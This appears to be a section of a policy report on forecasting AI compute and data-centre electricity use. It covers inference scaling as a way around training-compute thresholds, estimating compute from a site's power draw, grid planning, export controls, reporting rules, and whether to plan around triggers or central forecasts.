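A model whose main training run (pre-training) used 10²⁴ FLOP, and which was given 10,000 times the usual inference, would have an effective size of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform about as well as a model trained with almost 10²⁷ FLOP, but its training compute would be only a tenth of the EU's legal threshold and a hundredth of California's.

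Under the same rule, a developer could stay below a training threshold by using more inference. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 27 times the inference to match one trained with 10²⁶. The rule's value of 0.7 comes from research that found values between 0.5 and 1, so the multiple could be anywhere from 10 to 100. If every developer above 10²⁵ did this, Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that 165 models would perform at the 10²⁶ level in 2028, twice the number that the American laws would cover.

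There are good replies to parts of this argument:

- Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference, as Ord acknowledges, although laboratories keep raising that limit.
- Extra inference costs the developer at every use. With 100 times the inference per task, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many copies of the model, which limits the harm it could do quickly.
- Ord was writing when pre-training seemed to have stalled. Training compute has kept growing since, so the largest models still cross the thresholds.
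- California's law counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and Davis Polk finds that New York's also counts later training.

The last reply covers developers who spend more compute on later stages of training, but not those who spend it when people use the model. The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model has the same gap. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that only increases the model's reasoning time uses no training compute, so it falls below that threshold.

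Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to use a lot of inference, but notes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference in any measure of a model's capability. Ord makes a strong objection to that approach, which is that a training threshold regulates a dangerous object, while a threshold that includes inference depends on how each customer uses the model, which the developer may not know at release.

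*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that thresholds are necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, provided that regulators can also act on models below the threshold. The EU's AI Office can designate such a model as posing a systemic risk. California's legislators considered and dropped a weaker version, in which the attorney general would have had to ask them for new legislation.

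The argument makes the split between training and inference matter more to forecasters, and published estimates of that split vary widely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* puts training at about a fifth of compute, while one Epoch AI model put it at nine-tenths in 2024. That 4.5-fold difference would change the number of models above a training threshold by only about 1.6-fold. A threshold that included inference would be much harder to plan for, because the regulator would need a forecast of compute per task, one of the least certain factors in AI forecasting.

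### Grids, sites and export controls

A forecast that data centres will use 950 TWh worldwide in 2030 is little help to a utility in Ohio, which needs to know how many megawatts of demand each substation will get and in which year. Pipeline data are a reasonably good guide to where demand will appear, but a worse guide to when, because operators fill sites gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, as the IEA points out.

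Errors in these forecasts cost money before anyone builds anything. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Ostrovsky reports that some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts rather than actual demand. Texas also has many data centres, but its prices depend less on forecasts and rose much less.

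Some developers generate power on site instead of connecting to the grid. The IEA expects on-site gas generators to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centre demand by 2030, mostly in the US, but satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the planned projects. A utility that ignores on-site power will overestimate demand on its network. It may underestimate demand if it assumes developers will build everything they plan, because most of them would rather have a grid connection.

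RAND's study of AI power needs warned that American companies might move their data centres abroad if they couldn't get power at home, which would weaken the US lead in computing and make it easier for others to steal their technology. This warning supports faster permits whenever developers want more power than American grids can connect in time, and connection delays of five years or more already suggest that they do. The size of RAND's projection, 327 GW for 2030, matters only for deciding how many new power plants to support.

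Enforcing export controls requires a count of chips by destination. Equipment-based forecasts come closest to providing one, but they lack data on where custom AI chips go. The same gap makes it hard for officials to forecast how much computing a country will have in two years, and smuggling and companies that rent chips abroad make it harder.

### What a site's megawatts reveal

Governments that want to enforce a threshold, or an international agreement, may need to find large computing projects that nobody has declared. Power use is an obvious clue, but converting it into compute requires several uncertain factors:

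compute = site power × time × share of power reaching AI chips × peak FLOP per joule × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose inspectors know that a site has drawn 100 MW for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules. Ostrovsky says that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips, so the example assumes 25 to 50 per cent. An Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at 700 W, or 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, but chips bought four years apart differ almost fourfold in efficiency, so the example assumes 1 to 4 trillion. It also assumes that the chips run at 25 to 50 per cent of their peak speed.

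| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of power reaching the chips | 25% | 50% |
| Peak FLOP per joule | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 25% | 50% |
| Compute in 90 days at 100 MW | 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The range is 16-fold, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations lies inside it. If the three errors were independent and each range covered 90 per cent of cases, the combined 90 per cent range would narrow to about 0.8 to 4.5 × 10²⁶. Inspectors can't count on independence, though, because an operator hiding a training run will try to skew every factor in the same direction.

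Power readings are more useful for ruling out that a site reached a threshold. For each threshold, the next table gives the power below which a site could not reach it in 90 days, and the power above which a site used only to train one model would reach it in that time, even with the least efficient combination.

| Threshold | Could not reach it below | Would reach it above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 MW | 21 MW |
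| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13 MW | 206 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 129 MW | 2,060 MW |

When a site's power falls between the two columns, inspectors need other evidence. The lower limit also falls over time. If chip efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, in five years a site could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on about 2.4 MW, which many factories use. A developer could also divide a run among several linked sites, and Ord adds that inference spreads across locations much more easily than training. Governments will therefore learn less from watching the largest data centres than they used to.

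A site that draws enough power to train a large AI model may be used for something else. By Our World in Data's estimate, cryptocurrency mining uses as much electricity as 170 to 230 sites drawing 100 MW all year. An AI site may also be used to answer queries, rank social media posts or run small experiments.

The pattern of a data centre's power use is more informative than its average use. The IEA describes AI data centres whose server load repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. A sensor on the site's grid connection could detect these swings, but operators are installing batteries to smooth them, and on-site generators keep the load off the grid entirely. Generators and cooling equipment are still visible in satellite images. Construction also gives some warning, though it can be short. For example, xAI opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days.

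Estimates of chip shipments have a similar problem with precision. On the assumptions above, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 26,000 to 51,000 H100s, around 1 per cent of the AI chips Nvidia shipped in 2024. Estimates of total shipments are off by much more than that, so inspectors could not find one undeclared run by subtracting known chips from the total. They would need records of individual chips, which world forecasts of electricity or chips do not provide.

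### Which factor each policy changes

Policies to limit AI's electricity use or computing act on different factors in the identities, and some allow another factor to grow in response.

| Policy | Factor it changes | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for cooling and site overhead | PUE | Very little, because overhead is a small share of the cost of AI |
| Standards for chips' energy use | Energy per unit of compute | A little extra use, as electricity is also a small share of cost |
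| Standards for energy per task, met with better software | Compute per task | Extra use, which could exceed the saving |
| Limits on users or tasks | Users, or queries per user | Heavier tasks |
| Chip export controls | Servers installed in a country | Better algorithms, or chips rented abroad |
| Power permits and connection limits | A site's total electricity | More computing per watt |

Rebound is the biggest danger for the third policy, because published price elasticities vary enough that electricity use could either fall or rise. A government that wants to be sure of saving electricity could combine the standard with a limit on the site's power.

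Power permits cap electricity reliably but not computing, because an operator can replace old chips with more efficient ones. If chip efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the same 100 MW would support over five times as much compute after five years, and better algorithms would increase what that compute can do. Permits therefore suit governments worried about grids or emissions more than those worried about what AI systems can do.

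Chip controls work more directly on compute, but they also give companies that can't buy more chips a strong reason to get more from the ones they have, as DeepSeek did. Limits on use can be tighter, if a government is willing to impose them. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

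### Reporting rules and the missing factors

Most of the uncertainty in the better forecasts comes from factors that companies know but outsiders don't, such as how much power idle servers draw and what kinds of tasks customers run. Several governments require reports, but few of those reports cover these factors.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report each year the power of the installed equipment and the electricity it uses. Dividing the electricity used by the installed power and the number of hours in a year gives average power as a share of the maximum, a figure analysts now have to assume. The reports don't separate AI from other computing, so this share is an average over both.

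The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They have to give this information to the AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. A developer that doesn't know the model's energy consumption can estimate it from the compute, but that estimate provides no new information about energy per unit of compute.

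The American state laws require safety frameworks, transparency reports and notice of serious incidents, which don't help forecast electricity use. In early 2024 the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, but miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to discard the responses. This is a discouraging precedent for a compulsory survey of AI data centres, whose owners have larger legal budgets.

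The IEA reports that open data policies cover only 10 per cent of electricity consumption worldwide. It wants technology companies to disclose more and to work with grid operators on projections. The easiest useful figure to add to these disclosures would be average server power as a share of the maximum, reported separately for AI equipment, because operators already measure it and it reveals little about customers.

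### Ranges and triggers, or a central forecast

Policymakers face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Forecasts with a poor record make the dilemma worse, and officials disagree about how to use them.

One approach is to plan for a range and tie actions to triggers, which are measurable events that start a policy. In Illinois, for example, audits become compulsory 90 days after a developer first meets the size test, if that date falls after January 2028. ERCOT's demand for financial security works in a similar way for the grid, because developers show that their projects are serious by putting up money. Triggers don't require anyone to predict when something will happen, which forecasts of data centre electricity have failed to do.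 Flexible connections complement triggers by reducing a utility's losses when its forecast is wrong. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could free up 76 GW if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25 per cent by partly shutting down at peak times.

The main argument for a central forecast is that transformers and grid connections take years to arrive, so a utility that waits for a trigger will be late. Budgets also require a single number. A wide range is also easy to misuse politically, since a developer can quote the top of it to get a power plant approved and an opponent can quote the bottom to stop it. Central forecasts have sometimes been good enough, as the IEA's was for 2025.

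Planners who must commit to one number can use the range to choose it. Suppose a utility's median forecast of new demand is 10 GW, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale. If each gigawatt of shortage costs three times as much as each gigawatt of unused capacity, a standard result from inventory theory implies that building to the 75th percentile, or 14 GW, has the lowest expected cost. If unused capacity costs three times as much as a shortage, the utility should build to the 25th percentile, about 7 GW. The median is the right choice only when the two costs are equal, which is rare. Households usually pay for unused power lines, while data centre companies bear much of the cost of a delay, so a regulator and a developer could accept the same forecast and still want different amounts built.

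Planners can reasonably commit to a specific forecast for long-lived equipment, preferably one based on sites already under construction. Officials can easily change legal thresholds and staffing levels within a year or two, so these are better suited to triggers, which change a policy when a measured quantity reaches a set level. A trigger works only if someone measures that quantity. A government could tie a rule to training compute today because developers can count it, but a rule tied to average energy per task would depend on a figure that no leading company publishes.
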